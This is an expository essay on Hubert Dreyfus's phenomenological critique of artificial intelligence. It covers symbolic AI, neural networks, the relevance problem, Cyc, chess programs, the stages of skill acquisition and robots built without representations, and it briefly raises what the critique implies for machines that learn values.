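# Dreyfus's phenomenological critique of AI and what it implies for machines that learn values

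## Dreyfus, two kinds of AI and the terms of the dispute

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued for half a century that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) misunderstood what intelligence is. He thought people act intelligently because they are involved in a world that already matters to them, not because they apply rules to neutral facts to work out what to do. He drew on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from a close description of experience, and in particular on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Most of his writing about computers concerns intelligence, such as whether a program could follow a children's story or play good chess. But his central idea, that things matter to us before we describe them, also bears on the newer problem of how a machine could learn what people value.

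### How the critique grew

Dreyfus came to AI through his students. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that members of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came to his course on Heidegger in the 1960s. They told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in two thousand years and could leave the job to the laboratory. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that this connection led RAND to hire the philosopher as a consultant to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. His assessment was hostile, and RAND released the paper despite vigorous objections from Newell and Simon.

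In that paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared the field's forecasts with its results. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the chess program that he and Newell had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.) Dreyfus thought that the programs could not do three things that people do without effort: stay aware of what lies at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the situation forces them to resolve it. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Seymour Papert, one of the heads of the MIT laboratory, drafted a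 book-length reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He introduced Dreyfus's paper as a revival of "the old game of generating curious arguments" about AI, and he titled one chapter "Liars?".

*What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972, with a second edition in 1979 and a third in 1992, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In the third edition's introduction, Dreyfus (1992) called his work since 1965 "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition". He had begun with the relevance problem, which is how a system finds which of its facts bear on the present case. By 1979 he was arguing that common sense is mostly know-how, or skill in dealing with things and people. But, as he admitted, nobody had shown that know-how could not itself be written down as facts and rules. Stuart Dreyfus supplied the missing argument with an account of how people pass through five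 stages from novice to expert, which the brothers published in *Mind Over Machine* in 1986.

Critics answered that a description of how expertise feels does not show what produces it, and asked what could produce it if not symbols and rules. The brothers had guessed at something like holograms in the brain, which Dreyfus later called unconvincing. Neural network researchers then gave him a much better answer. By 1992 he could present the book as a view of a period that had ended. In the 2007 paper, he reviews several attempts to build AI on Heidegger's ideas and asks what such a machine would still lack. All this is Dreyfus's own account of how his thinking developed, written afterwards, and it is probably tidier than what happened.

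Dreyfus taught for almost half a century at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 1991 published an influential commentary on Heidegger's *Being and Time*. His colleague Hans Sluga, in the University of California's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, identifies "knowing how comes before knowing that" as the central idea of his reading of Heidegger.

### Symbolic AI

The AI that Dreyfus first attacked stores facts as symbols and acts by applying explicit rules to them. The philosopher John Haugeland later named this approach "good old-fashioned AI"; it is also called symbolic AI. Its classic statement is Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture.

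Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built from them. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, including humans, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence.

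Their small example is an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. With numbers put in, take 5X + 2 = 3X + 10. The program has a description of what a solution looks like, namely X alone on the left and a number on the right. It compares the equation with that description and removes the differences one at a time, using only steps that leave the answer unchanged:

- subtract 3X from both sides, which gives 2X + 2 = 10;
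- subtract 2 from both sides, which gives 2X = 8;
- divide both sides by 2, which gives X = 4.

The program needs no information about what X stands for, whether apples or metres. Brey illustrates the general point with the word "dog", which doesn't look like a dog or have any natural connection to one. A program processes the word by applying rules to its form. Newell and Simon thought that enough machinery of this sort would amount to a mind, but they said plainly that this was an empirical hypothesis and could be false.

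Dreyfus recognised the idea from earlier philosophy. Hobbes had said that reasoning is calculation, Descartes had said that the mind works on inner representations, and Leibniz had wanted an alphabet in which to write all knowledge. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had unknowingly turned this rationalist tradition into a research programme, and so had put it to the test.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early version. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he took up the suggestion that the nervous system may not store pictures of what it has encountered. On this view, experience alters the connections, so that the next similar stimulus follows the altered path and triggers the right response without a separate step of looking something up.

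The perceptron has a layer of sensory units, a layer of association units and some response units. An association unit fires when the signals reaching it add up to a fixed threshold. Suppose a triangle activates six association units, three wired to response 1 and three to response 2, each with a strength of 1. The totals are tied at three, and response 1 wins by chance. It shuts down the units wired to response 2, and the three that stay active gain strength, say from 1 to 2. When the same triangle appears again, response 1 wins by six to three. If the triangle then moves slightly, so that it activates only two of the strengthened units and three wired to response 2, response 1 still wins, by four to three. The machine has extended what it learned to a new case, which researchers call generalisation, without storing a triangle anywhere in it.

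Later researchers mostly trained networks by correction. A trainer presents an input, compares the network's output with the desired one, and calculates for every connection whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have made the difference smaller. If an input of 2 passes through a connection of strength 0.5, the output is 1. If the trainer wanted 1.6, the procedure raises the strength a little and goes on to the next example. In a network with several layers, the calculation runs backwards from the output, layer by layer, which is why the method is called back propagation. Engineers train today's large language models, the networks behind chatbots, by this kind of correction on a much larger scale.

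Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare the two programmes in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Newell and Simon took problem solving as their model of intelligence, while Rosenblatt took learning. Both sides had early successes and made exaggerated claims. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory together, published a mathematical attack on perceptrons, and within a year or so research on networks had shrunk to a few poorly funded projects. The brothers thought the defeat undeserved, since the theorems covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Interest revived in the 1980s, and Dreyfus welcomed it because networks were working devices that responded to situations without rules relating their features. His later doubts about networks concern what they count as similar.

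### The hammer and the picture gallery

Dreyfus's alternative to both pictures of the mind starts with tools. To a carpenter driving nails, a hammer is something for hammering, not a wooden shaft with a metal head. It belongs with the nails, the boards, the house being built and the carpenter's own skill. Heidegger calls things that people deal with in use *ready-to-hand*. When someone stops and contemplates the hammer, it becomes what he calls *present-at-hand*, an object with a weight, a length and a shape.

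For years Dreyfus read this as a division of the world into tools and other things, but he corrected that reading in 2007. He now thought that "ready-to-hand" describes how things draw a person into action, so a hammer lying in a drawer is not ready-to-hand. Someone absorbed in leaving a room experiences only a way out, not a door. He called this felt pull towards a response a *solicitation*. When a classroom gets too warm, the windows solicit the teacher to open them, while the chalk dust in the corners solicits nothing.

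Solicitations presuppose someone who already knows their way around. Heidegger calls this involved, practical familiarity with one's surroundings *being-in-the-world*, and in his view it comes before any thinking about them. The "world" here is the human one of rooms, jobs and errands, as distinct from the physical universe. Dreyfus uses *coping* to mean the activity itself, which is skilled everyday action done without deliberation.

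Merleau-Ponty added an account of how this familiarity grows. After a year in a city, a turning that once looked like any other looks like the way to the station. Earlier walks have changed how the street looks, so the resident need not recall them and work out the route. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between a person's past and how things look to them the *intentional arc*. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, explained how the loop works. When a situation calls for no definite response, or the response turns out badly, the learner starts to tell apart situations that used to look the same, and each of these then calls for a more exact response.

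A tendency that Dreyfus called *maximal grip* keeps the loop going. Merleau-Ponty's example is a picture in a gallery. Every picture has a distance from which it is best seen, and visitors move closer or further back until they find it, without measuring anything. Dreyfus's own example is a good tennis player, who feels the arm go up and the racket move to the right angle as though the court, the opponent and the ball were drawing out the stroke. The player could not say what the best stroke would be, but can feel a tension when the stroke is off and feel it ease as the stroke improves.

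These are descriptions of what acting is like. They do not establish what the brain is doing at the time, and much of the dispute is about how far anyone can justifiably infer brain processes from such descriptions.

### Representation

The word "representation" causes the most trouble in that dispute. Here it means an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and can be used when the thing is absent. For example, the belief that there is a light switch beside the bedroom door is a representation. Someone can use it to make plans while on a train, and can go on wrongly holding it after an electrician has moved the switch.

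In *Coping with Intentionality*, Rouse uses the same object to show how coping differs. When someone reaches in the dark for a switch that isn't there, the hand gropes and the action briefly breaks down, rather than continuing as a false reach. As Rouse describes it, coping is directed at a person's actual surroundings and cannot be about something that does not exist.

Some writers use "representation" more loosely, for any trace of past experience that guides behaviour. In that sense, the strengthened connections in Rosenblatt's machine are representations, and Dreyfus accepted that the brain might have them too, though "only in the very weak sense". He disputed the stronger claim that skilled action depends on inner states that describe the world or the agent's goal.

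### What Dreyfus left open

Dreyfus did not think every form of AI was impossible. In 1965 he expected steady progress on problems with complete and explicit rules, and he recommended that people and computers work together on some others. The rest, he wrote, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. In 1992 he said that symbolic AI had reached a dead end but that its failure did not prove it impossible. By 2007 he had listed what a machine would need for things to be significant to it as they are to people. Its program would have to model a body close to the human one, along with human needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of building such a model. An opponent can therefore answer him either by denying that a machine needs everything on the list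 or by showing that engineers can supply it.

Dreyfus never made how a machine might acquire values his main subject. Sluga remembered him as a philosopher of knowledge, perception and action with no specific concern with ethics. But he came close to the subject at least three times: in a 1972 chapter titled "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs", in a 1992 passage on who supplies the reward when a machine learns by reward, and in the list of 2007. Researchers now study the problem directly as value learning, which covers methods for using people's behaviour, judgements or words to infer what they want or approve of.

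Suppose Dreyfus was right that things matter to people before they know any facts or rules about them. A machine can get values only from data about people, a reward signal or instructions. Can it come to care about the right things that way, or must something already matter to it before it can learn what matters to us?

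## Rules, facts and the problem of relevance

By the end of the 1960s, AI programs had fallen well short of the forecasts, yet researchers stayed confident. Dreyfus thought that their results could not explain this confidence, so he looked for its source in their assumptions about the brain, the mind, knowledge and the world. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, pointed out in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that slow progress might reveal a barrier, as Dreyfus believed, or might be normal when solving hard problems. To show that there was a barrier, Dreyfus needed an argument as well as evidence of slow progress.

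### Four assumptions

The *biological assumption* is that the brain works, at some level, with something like on/off switches. It seemed plausible because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus answers that this does not make the brain digital. In a digital machine each element stands for a definite symbol, whereas an analogue device carries information in a continuously varying quantity, such as length on a slide rule. If the brain carries information in how often a neuron fires, it is analogue, even though each firing is all-or-nothing. Even a brain with digital parts might be a network of random connections that runs no program. This assumption matters least to the dispute, since engineers need not copy the brain.

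The *psychological assumption* is that the mind works on bits of information by following formal rules, as a program does. Dreyfus objects that a process can fit a calculation without anything carrying it out. Planets, for example, stay in their orbits without solving differential equations. He also finds the evidence weak. Newell and Simon compared what people reported while solving problems with the steps of a program, and claimed a complete explanation of one person's behaviour "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Where the program took a step that the person had not reported, they supposed that the person had taken it unconsciously. This supposition is fair as a working hypothesis, but they then counted the programs as evidence for it.

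The *epistemological assumption* is that rules can describe all orderly human behavior, and that a machine can use those rules to reproduce it, whether or not people follow them. Dreyfus considers two successes that seemed to support this assumption. One is physics, since human bodies obey physical laws and a computer can in principle solve the equations. Dreyfus agrees but replies that a computer simulating brain chemistry would be processing facts about chemicals, while AI researchers wanted programs that reason with facts about the everyday world.

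The other success is in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had found rules for which sentences speakers accept as grammatical. Dreyfus replies that such rules leave out how people use sentences. For example, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. A listener finds the sentence odd but understands it, while a program with rules about the sizes of objects that fit into pens would have to reject it or guess.

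His concession about physics is larger than he makes it sound. If a digital computer could simulate a brain, it could behave intelligently, and his objection would apply only to one way of programming it. A reviewer of the 1972 edition in The New York Review of Books noticed this difficulty and could not follow Dreyfus's answer to it. Dreyfus also cites a physical limit, under which a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than 10<sup>93</sup> bits. That limit rules out searching every branch of an enormous tree of possibilities, but it does not show that simulating one brain would take anything like that much processing.

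Lastly, the *ontological assumption* is that everything relevant to intelligence breaks down into facts that are independent of each other and of any situation. Minsky estimated that sensible behaviour in ordinary situations would take about a hundred thousand facts, and a very great intelligence a million. He invited anyone unconvinced to multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus replies with the example of a chair. Something is a chair because of its use, which depends on tables, on tiredness and on the way knees bend. Chairs would be useless to us if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. Adding "something one can sit on" to a list of features does not help much, because people also sit on saddles, thrones and toilets. The example shows only that a short list of facts fails, so Dreyfus turns to an argument about rules to show that a long one would fail too.

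### Rules for applying rules

The argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it starts by granting the opponent's view:

1. Suppose that people do everything orderly by following rules.
2. To follow a rule of language, a speaker has to recognise the situations it fits, including what the other person intends.
3. Recognising a situation is itself something orderly, so by the first step it takes further rules.
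4. The speaker has to recognise the situations that those rules fit, which takes more rules, and so on without end.

People do manage to talk, so at some point they must apply a rule without another rule to guide them. Dreyfus says that both sides accept this but disagree about where the regress stops. For Wittgenstein, it stops wherever the practical situation makes the meaning obvious, which varies with what people are doing. For a computer, it stops at data that need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card. Dreyfus compares this to the way a red spot triggers feeding behaviour in a herring gull chick. He finds it incredible that all human behaviour rests on fixed triggers of that kind.

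The regress argument refutes the idea that every application of a rule needs another rule, but programmers never needed that idea. A processor's circuits carry out an instruction without a further instruction for how to do so. Dreyfus admits that a full refutation would have to show that the world cannot be analysed into context-free data. The regress therefore shows how much symbolic AI depends on the ontological assumption, but it does not defeat symbolic AI by itself.

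The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also questioned Wittgenstein's view that the regress ends in shared human practices. If it does, the reviewer argued, then there are facts about those practices, and Dreyfus had given no reason to think them inexplicable. The reviewer saw no reason why a programmer couldn't give a machine knowledge of those facts, or of some rough but adequate version. Dreyfus replies that people acquire these practices by training, as they learn to swim, and that nobody ever spells out what they are learning. That reply works only if he is right that skill is something other than hidden rules.

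### A world of blocks

In the early 1970s researchers thought they could start with a world so small that its facts stayed fixed. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT, took typed commands in English and moved simulated blocks, pyramids and a box with a simulated hand. It could work out which block "it" referred to and reason from what its user said. One user told SHRDLU that he owned nothing that supported a pyramid, then asked whether he owned the box. A pyramid was standing in the box, so SHRDLU correctly answered no.

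Minsky and Papert called such a domain a *micro-world*. They admitted that almost every statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but they hoped to build many and learn from them. Dreyfus thought they had borrowed this hope from physics. A physicist can start with a simple system and add to it, because the same elements and laws turn up everywhere. But SHRDLU decided whether someone owned a thing by checking for a label that read "owned", and that is not a small piece of what people mean by owning. Simon, who was no ally of Dreyfus, made much the same point when he wrote that to understand ownership, SHRDLU would have to do things like remember how it got the box or look for a receipt.

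Attempts to extend SHRDLU soon stalled. A 1973 funding proposal from MIT reported that several people had been adding to it without getting very far, and attributed this to the complicated details of the original program. Two years later another proposal said that extending such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". Winograd later described the programs of the period as brittle. Dreyfus had predicted the failure, but it does not prove his explanation, because it also fits the 1973 proposal's explanation that the program was too complicated to build on.

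### The birthday party

In 1972 Dreyfus complained that no AI program made use of expectations. A year later Minsky proposed a way to supply them. A *frame* is a data structure for a typical situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top level holds what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for details, which the program fills with the usual values until it learns otherwise. A program with a birthday frame would expect presents before anyone mentioned them. Dreyfus called this a step forward.

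He tested the idea on a story by Minsky's student Eugene Charniak. It is Jack's birthday, and Janet and Penny go to a shop for presents. Janet decides to buy a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Readers know that "it" is the new kite, although Penny has just mentioned the old one. Papert and his colleague Ira Goldstein explained that a program could also identify the right kite if its birthday frame included the rule that someone who has a thing does not want another.

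The rule has exceptions, since people are glad to have more dollar bills, cookies or marbles. These exceptions have their own exceptions. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for a normal child, though perhaps not for one obsessed with marbles. Every such rule holds only if everything else is equal, and Dreyfus claims that nobody can fully spell out what "everything else" covers.

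A second regress arises because the program must first choose the birthday frame. A story that mentions well-dressed babies and new toys might describe a birthday party or a beauty contest. The program must identify which details are relevant, but that depends on the kind of occasion. The programmer could add a frame for the wider setting, but the program would then have to choose that frame too. Dreyfus also describes the difficulty as a circle. A program must identify the relevant features before it can match the present situation to a past one, but which features are relevant depends on which past situation is the match. He thinks people escape the circle because they never start from outside a situation, just as a guest at a birthday party was already on the way there with a present.

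Here too, Dreyfus does not prove his conclusion. A program could guess a frame, check how well the details fit, and try another if they don't. Dreyfus calls this an implausible account of what people do, and he may be right, but an engineer can ignore that as long as the program makes good guesses early. Dreyfus himself wrote only that the idea "may involve a contradiction" and left the question to further research.

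### Anything might matter

Dreyfus's example of a racing handicapper shows why it is hard to guess which facts will be relevant. A handicapper usually considers a horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition, and a program that used only these might do well. But the horse may have an allergy, or the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. An experienced handicapper does not look out for quarrels, but on hearing of one sees at once that it bears on the bet.

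A program would need a store of facts about allergies and quarrels, and a way to find the relevant ones. As Dreyfus describes the search, the program first classifies the situation, then looks through its facts for any that could matter in situations of that type, and finally works out which of them matter in this one. He adds that a program takes longer to find what it needs as its store grows, while people find what they need more easily the more they know.

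As Dreyfus had expected, programs did well where the designer could settle in advance what might matter. MYCIN, a medical program of 1976, diagnosed blood infections with rules that each combined a few test results and facts about the patient. In 90 per cent of the cases its makers gave to a panel of judges, most judges thought its decisions were the same as their own or just as good.

Logicians call a narrower version of the relevance problem the *frame problem*, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. Suppose a robot paints a block red. A program that reasons by logic must also derive that the block's position, weight and shape have not changed. With 20 possible actions and 50 properties, the programmer might have to write 1,000 statements, nearly all specifying that an action leaves a property unchanged.

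McCarthy and others answered with *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if new information counts against it, so nobody has to list the exceptions beforehand. The program can assume that a property stays the same until something changes it. It can also assume that Jack doesn't want a second kite, and drop that assumption if told that his kite is broken. In his 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, McCarthy complained that Dreyfus had passed over this work.

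It answers the regress of exceptions well, but it does not give a program a way to identify which new facts count against its assumptions. If the story mentions that the dog has been in Jack's room, a reader may wonder about the kite. Dreyfus replied to McCarthy and others the same year in "Response to My Critics", but he had already given his most important answer to McCarthy in the book. There he argued that rules about when to use a rule are only more facts, and the program has to find the right ones among those too.

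Those who share McCarthy's view could treat finding relevant facts as a problem of efficient search. Dreyfus's claim that more facts must slow retrieval is too strong, because a good index finds one record among millions almost as fast as among thousands. But an index works best for questions its designer foresaw, and few designers would foresee that hay fever could matter in a horse race.

But handicappers also miss relevant facts and lose bets. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused Dreyfus of demanding that machines always be as intelligent as people sometimes are. Papert's 1968 reply, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", had made a similar complaint about what he called the "superhuman human" fallacy. If a machine only has to find what matters about as often as people do, the regress argument doesn't show that search will fail. To find out whether it does, somebody would have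 to build a very large store of facts and try searching it.

### Cyc

In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the common sense that authors take for granted in their readers. Dreyfus quotes some of its facts, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat thought earlier researchers had failed because they chose categories to suit one narrow task. He wanted general categories and a store of knowledge at least 10,000 times larger than that of a typical program built on expert rules. He wanted Cyc to understand books and articles well enough to learn from them by itself, and gave the project a 60 per cent chance of success.

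Lenat knew how much knowledge a simple text can require. If Mary sees a dog in the window and wants it, readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if she smashes it or presses her nose up against it, they take "it" to mean the window. Dreyfus thought that readers settle this by imagining themselves in front of the shop, not by consulting facts about dogs and glass. Lenat agreed that searches would slow down as Cyc grew, and proposed to study how people narrow their searches and add that knowledge to the system. He also expected Cyc to learn by analogy, looking for further similarities wherever it had found a few. Dreyfus objected that any two things are alike in countless ways, so a program needs some sense of which similarities are worth pursuing.

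In 1992 Dreyfus thought it highly likely that this kind of AI would be over by the end of the century, but Cyc continued past that date. In 1994 Lenat moved it into a company, Cycorp, which he led until his death in 2023, and it grew to include millions of hand-written facts and rules. It found some commercial uses but did not become the general reader and learner that Lenat had planned. This supports Dreyfus's argument better than SHRDLU does, because Lenat's team took the relevance problem seriously and worked on it for decades, though it still shows only that one very large attempt fell short.

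### Rules that nobody notices

Defenders of symbolic AI had another reply, which did not depend on any program. They said that people do find what is relevant, so the knowledge that lets them do it must be in their heads in some form. They could not see what it could be except facts and rules, applied too quickly for anyone to notice. Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs from the knowledge of experts, believed that patient questioning could uncover an expert's unconscious rules. Newell and Simon admitted that the main evidence for their hypothesis was the lack of any specific rival.

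Dreyfus replies that an adult who learned to tie shoelaces by following a rule as a child does not necessarily still follow that rule unconsciously. Assuming so would be like saying that cyclists who learned with training wheels now ride on invisible ones. He also asks why "the idea is in the pen" still sounds odd after we have understood it, if an unconscious rule already covers it. Even a complete list of someone's beliefs, he says, would leave out the moods, concerns and skills that determine which beliefs matter at the moment. This is his reply to those who argue that a long enough list must capture everything people know, since they know only a finite number of things.

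Not all of this is convincing. A program could work out what a sentence means and also register that the wording is unusual. That people are not aware of following rules doesn't prove much either, since speakers cannot state most of the grammar of their own language, and Dreyfus accepts that Chomsky had described a good deal of it with rules. Neural networks weakened the "what else?" argument most, by providing a working alternative. They showed that intelligence might not need stored rules, though not that the brain has none.

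### Chess and the failed forecasts

Dreyfus's critics most enjoyed attacking him over chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, beat Dreyfus, two years after he had mocked the standard of computer chess. Papert used the game against him. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Dreyfus admitted the defeat "a trifle gracelessly", but also thought old chess results had little bearing on what machines would eventually do. Dreyfus never held that a computer could not play chess well. In 1979 he wrote that a world champion program was possible in principle, because only the type, colour and position of the pieces can matter on a chessboard.

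Dreyfus made a forecast about expertise that turned out to be wrong. By 1977 a program called CHESS 4.5 was beating some expert players by examining about three million positions for a move, while a master looks at fewer than a hundred. Dreyfus's explanation was that masters can consider so few because they have a sense of the whole game. Whether a player's pieces are overextended, for example, depends on the player's long-range plan as well as on where the pieces stand. He concluded that wherever expertise comes from experience, some experts would continue to outperform the best programs. Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, refuted that for chess when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

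The reviewer had identified the mistake more than twenty years earlier. Dreyfus often wrote about "zeroing in" on what matters in a problem. This could mean finding what matters, which a machine has to do, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine can't. It could also mean the experience of a position suddenly making sense. Perhaps no machine can have that experience, but he had not shown that a machine needs it, and Deep Blue found good moves without seeing the board as Kasparov did.

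Dreyfus was much more successful in predicting that programs built on hand-written facts and rules would stall on ordinary talk and stories, where a designer cannot decide beforehand what will matter. Today's language models handle stories like the one about Jack's kite easily, but they do so without hand-written rules about birthday presents.

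## Skilled action and whether it needs representations

Dreyfus's main answer to the idea of hidden rules was the five-stage account of skill from *Mind Over Machine*. It describes an adult learning from an instructor, and Dreyfus retold it in 2002 using chess and driving as examples. People learn many other skills as children, by imitation or by trial and error, but instruction makes the early rules easy to see.

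### From novice to expert

A *novice* learns to recognise features that take no experience to identify, and learns rules for using them. In chess, novices are taught that each type of piece has a fixed value wherever it stands, such as five for a rook and three for a bishop. They should exchange pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more than the lost ones. When no such exchange is available, they should try to control the centre, which another rule defines. Novices play slowly because they are trying to remember all this.

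An *advanced beginner* has seen enough chess positions to recognise some things that have no exact definition, such as a weakened king's side. The instructor can now give advice like "attack a weakened king's side", which a novice could not use. A driver at this stage changes gear partly by the sound of the engine, and learns to recognise a straining engine by hearing examples, which no description can replace.

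At the stage of *competence*, the player notices more than anyone could weigh up, and copes by choosing a plan. Someone who decides to attack the enemy king can ignore the weaknesses this opens up in their own position and give up pieces the attack does not need. No rule settles which plan to choose, so a competent player feels responsible for the result, whereas a novice who loses can blame the rules. The competent player feels a kind of elation when a plan works and feels a mistake in the pit of the stomach.

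*Proficient* players, whom Dreyfus equates with chess masters, no longer choose a plan. They see at once that a position calls for an attack, but they still have to calculate how to carry it out. *Experts*, the international masters and grandmasters, also see the move. A grandmaster may see two attacking positions quite differently because they call for different moves. Grandmasters can play almost as well at five to ten seconds a move, and Dreyfus infers that they hardly analyse at all at this speed.

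Dreyfus thinks people need emotional involvement to move from competence to proficiency. In his view, good and bad results strengthen some responses and weaken others only in learners who care about the results and stop testing rules with detachment. If so, something has to matter to learners before they can become skilled. But he cites no comparison of involved and detached learners, and DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero has since become skilled without emotion. In 2017 it reached a superhuman standard by playing against itself and adjusting its neural network according to who won. The results changed its responses, as Dreyfus says they must, but its designers had assigned a number to winning instead of making it care.

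### What happens to the rules

On this account, people use rules to learn a skill and later stop using them, as a cyclist does with training wheels. A tennis player may have started by following the instruction to hold the racket perpendicular to the court, but Dreyfus says experience has since shaped the swing in ways too subtle for that instruction to produce.

But new rules may have replaced the old ones. The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1982 that practice turns instructions into quick condition-and-action rules, which the person can no longer put into words. Expertise would then feel just as Dreyfus describes it. Dreyfus's own description of the expert resembles such a set of rules, because he says the brain sorts situations into classes, with one action for each class. He mentions an estimate that a chess master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of position. The figure goes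 back to Simon, who took it as the number of patterns stored in a master's memory.

In *Mind Over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers describe an experiment they ran with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. So playing fast chess well does not require the attention that adding takes up. But following rules of Anderson's kind would not require that attention either, so the result fits both accounts.

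The dispute matters to anyone who tries to learn what people know by asking them. If Dreyfus is right, experts who have to state their rules fall back on the ones they used when they were merely competent, and a program built on those rules will be competent at best. If knowing what matters is a skill, people who have to state their values might also fall back on rules from an earlier stage.

### Three claims about representation

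When Dreyfus writes that skilled action happens "without representation", he could mean any of these claims:

- While absorbed in what they are doing, experts do not *experience* themselves as having a goal or a rule in mind.
- No representation, conscious or unconscious, *guides* what they do.
- No inner state of any kind has *content*, meaning that it is about something and can fit it well or badly.

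Dreyfus's descriptions of skill support the claim about experience. His Berkeley colleague John Searle held that an action needs a goal in the agent's mind, or at least one that the agent could consciously have. Otherwise, Searle argued, people could not tell moving an arm themselves from having it moved by an electrode in the brain. Dreyfus replied that expert tennis players do not feel themselves causing a stroke, yet it is still their own action because they could stop if they wanted to. He agreed that the stroke can succeed or fail, and denied only that the player must have success in mind.

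Descriptions of experience are not enough to show that skilled action is guided without representations, since an unconscious representation would not show up in them. Dreyfus borrows an analogy from Merleau-Ponty. A soap film forms a sphere because each part responds to the forces next to it, and nothing in the film represents a sphere. Similarly, a river runs downhill without representing the lowest point. So a process can reach an end without representing it. Whether a tennis stroke works this way is a question about the brain, and Dreyfus relies on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how animals' brains respond to what they sense. He also argues that he cannot be representing the right way to turn his racket, because he does not know what he does when he returns a ball, but this shows only that he has no representation he could report.

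Research on fast sports gives some reason to think that representations do guide skilled movement. Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded cricket batsmen's eye movements and reported in 2000 that the batsmen looked to the spot where the ball would bounce before it got there. One explanation is that the batsmen's brains predict the bounce. A follower of Dreyfus can say instead that practice has trained their eyes to respond directly to the ball's early flight, without any prediction. How batting feels to the batsman does not show which explanation is right.

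In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus wrote that absorbed skills have a kind of content, but one that is "non-conceptual, non-propositional, non-rational and non-linguistic", though some of his phrases suggest that they have none. For example, a hand reaching for a doorknob already has roughly the right shape, and that shape can be wrong. *Representation and deliberate action*, a paper on his use of Merleau-Ponty, argues that what a representation is depends on the level at which a theory places it. At one extreme, it is something conscious that comes between the perceiver and the world. Dreyfus's descriptions are good evidence only against representations of that kind.

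### Robots without a model of the world

A machine that acted skilfully without representations would at least show that the claim about guidance could be true. In the 1980s two projects at MIT came close to trying to build one. The laboratory there had become less hostile to Dreyfus by then, and in March 1986, under a new director, it let graduate students invite him to give a talk on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*.

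The same year, Rodney Brooks, who built robots there, published a criticism of the usual way of controlling them. A typical robot made a description of its surroundings, planned its movements from the description and then carried them out. If anything moved in the meantime, the description was out of date. Brooks had his robots keep checking their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He connected sensing to movement in layers. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the robot went on avoiding obstacles whatever else it was doing.

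Dreyfus had written in 1972 that the meaningful objects people live among are the world itself, not a model of it in the mind. Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but he agreed with Dreyfus that people's actions depend closely on having a body. Brooks rejected the detailed models of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals. The survey *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which he calls the reading that he forbade all representation "invalid" and allows "representations which are partial models of the world".

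Dreyfus called Brooks's robots an important advance, but thought Brooks had avoided the relevance problem without solving it. He compared the robots to ants. The robots respond to a few fixed features that their sensors can detect, and they do not learn. A robot that can detect only obstacles and open space never has to work out which of many facts matters at the moment.

Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then worked on a humanoid robot, Cog, which they hoped would speak, handle objects and explore. By 2007, according to Dreyfus, Cog had achieved none of its goals and was in a museum. Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students, but Dreyfus blamed the assumption that human intelligence is on a continuum with insect intelligence. He repeated his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Brooks's approach did better with modest tasks.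 In 2002 iRobot, a company he co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that worked without a map of the house. A new model in 2015 added a map so that it could clean more systematically.

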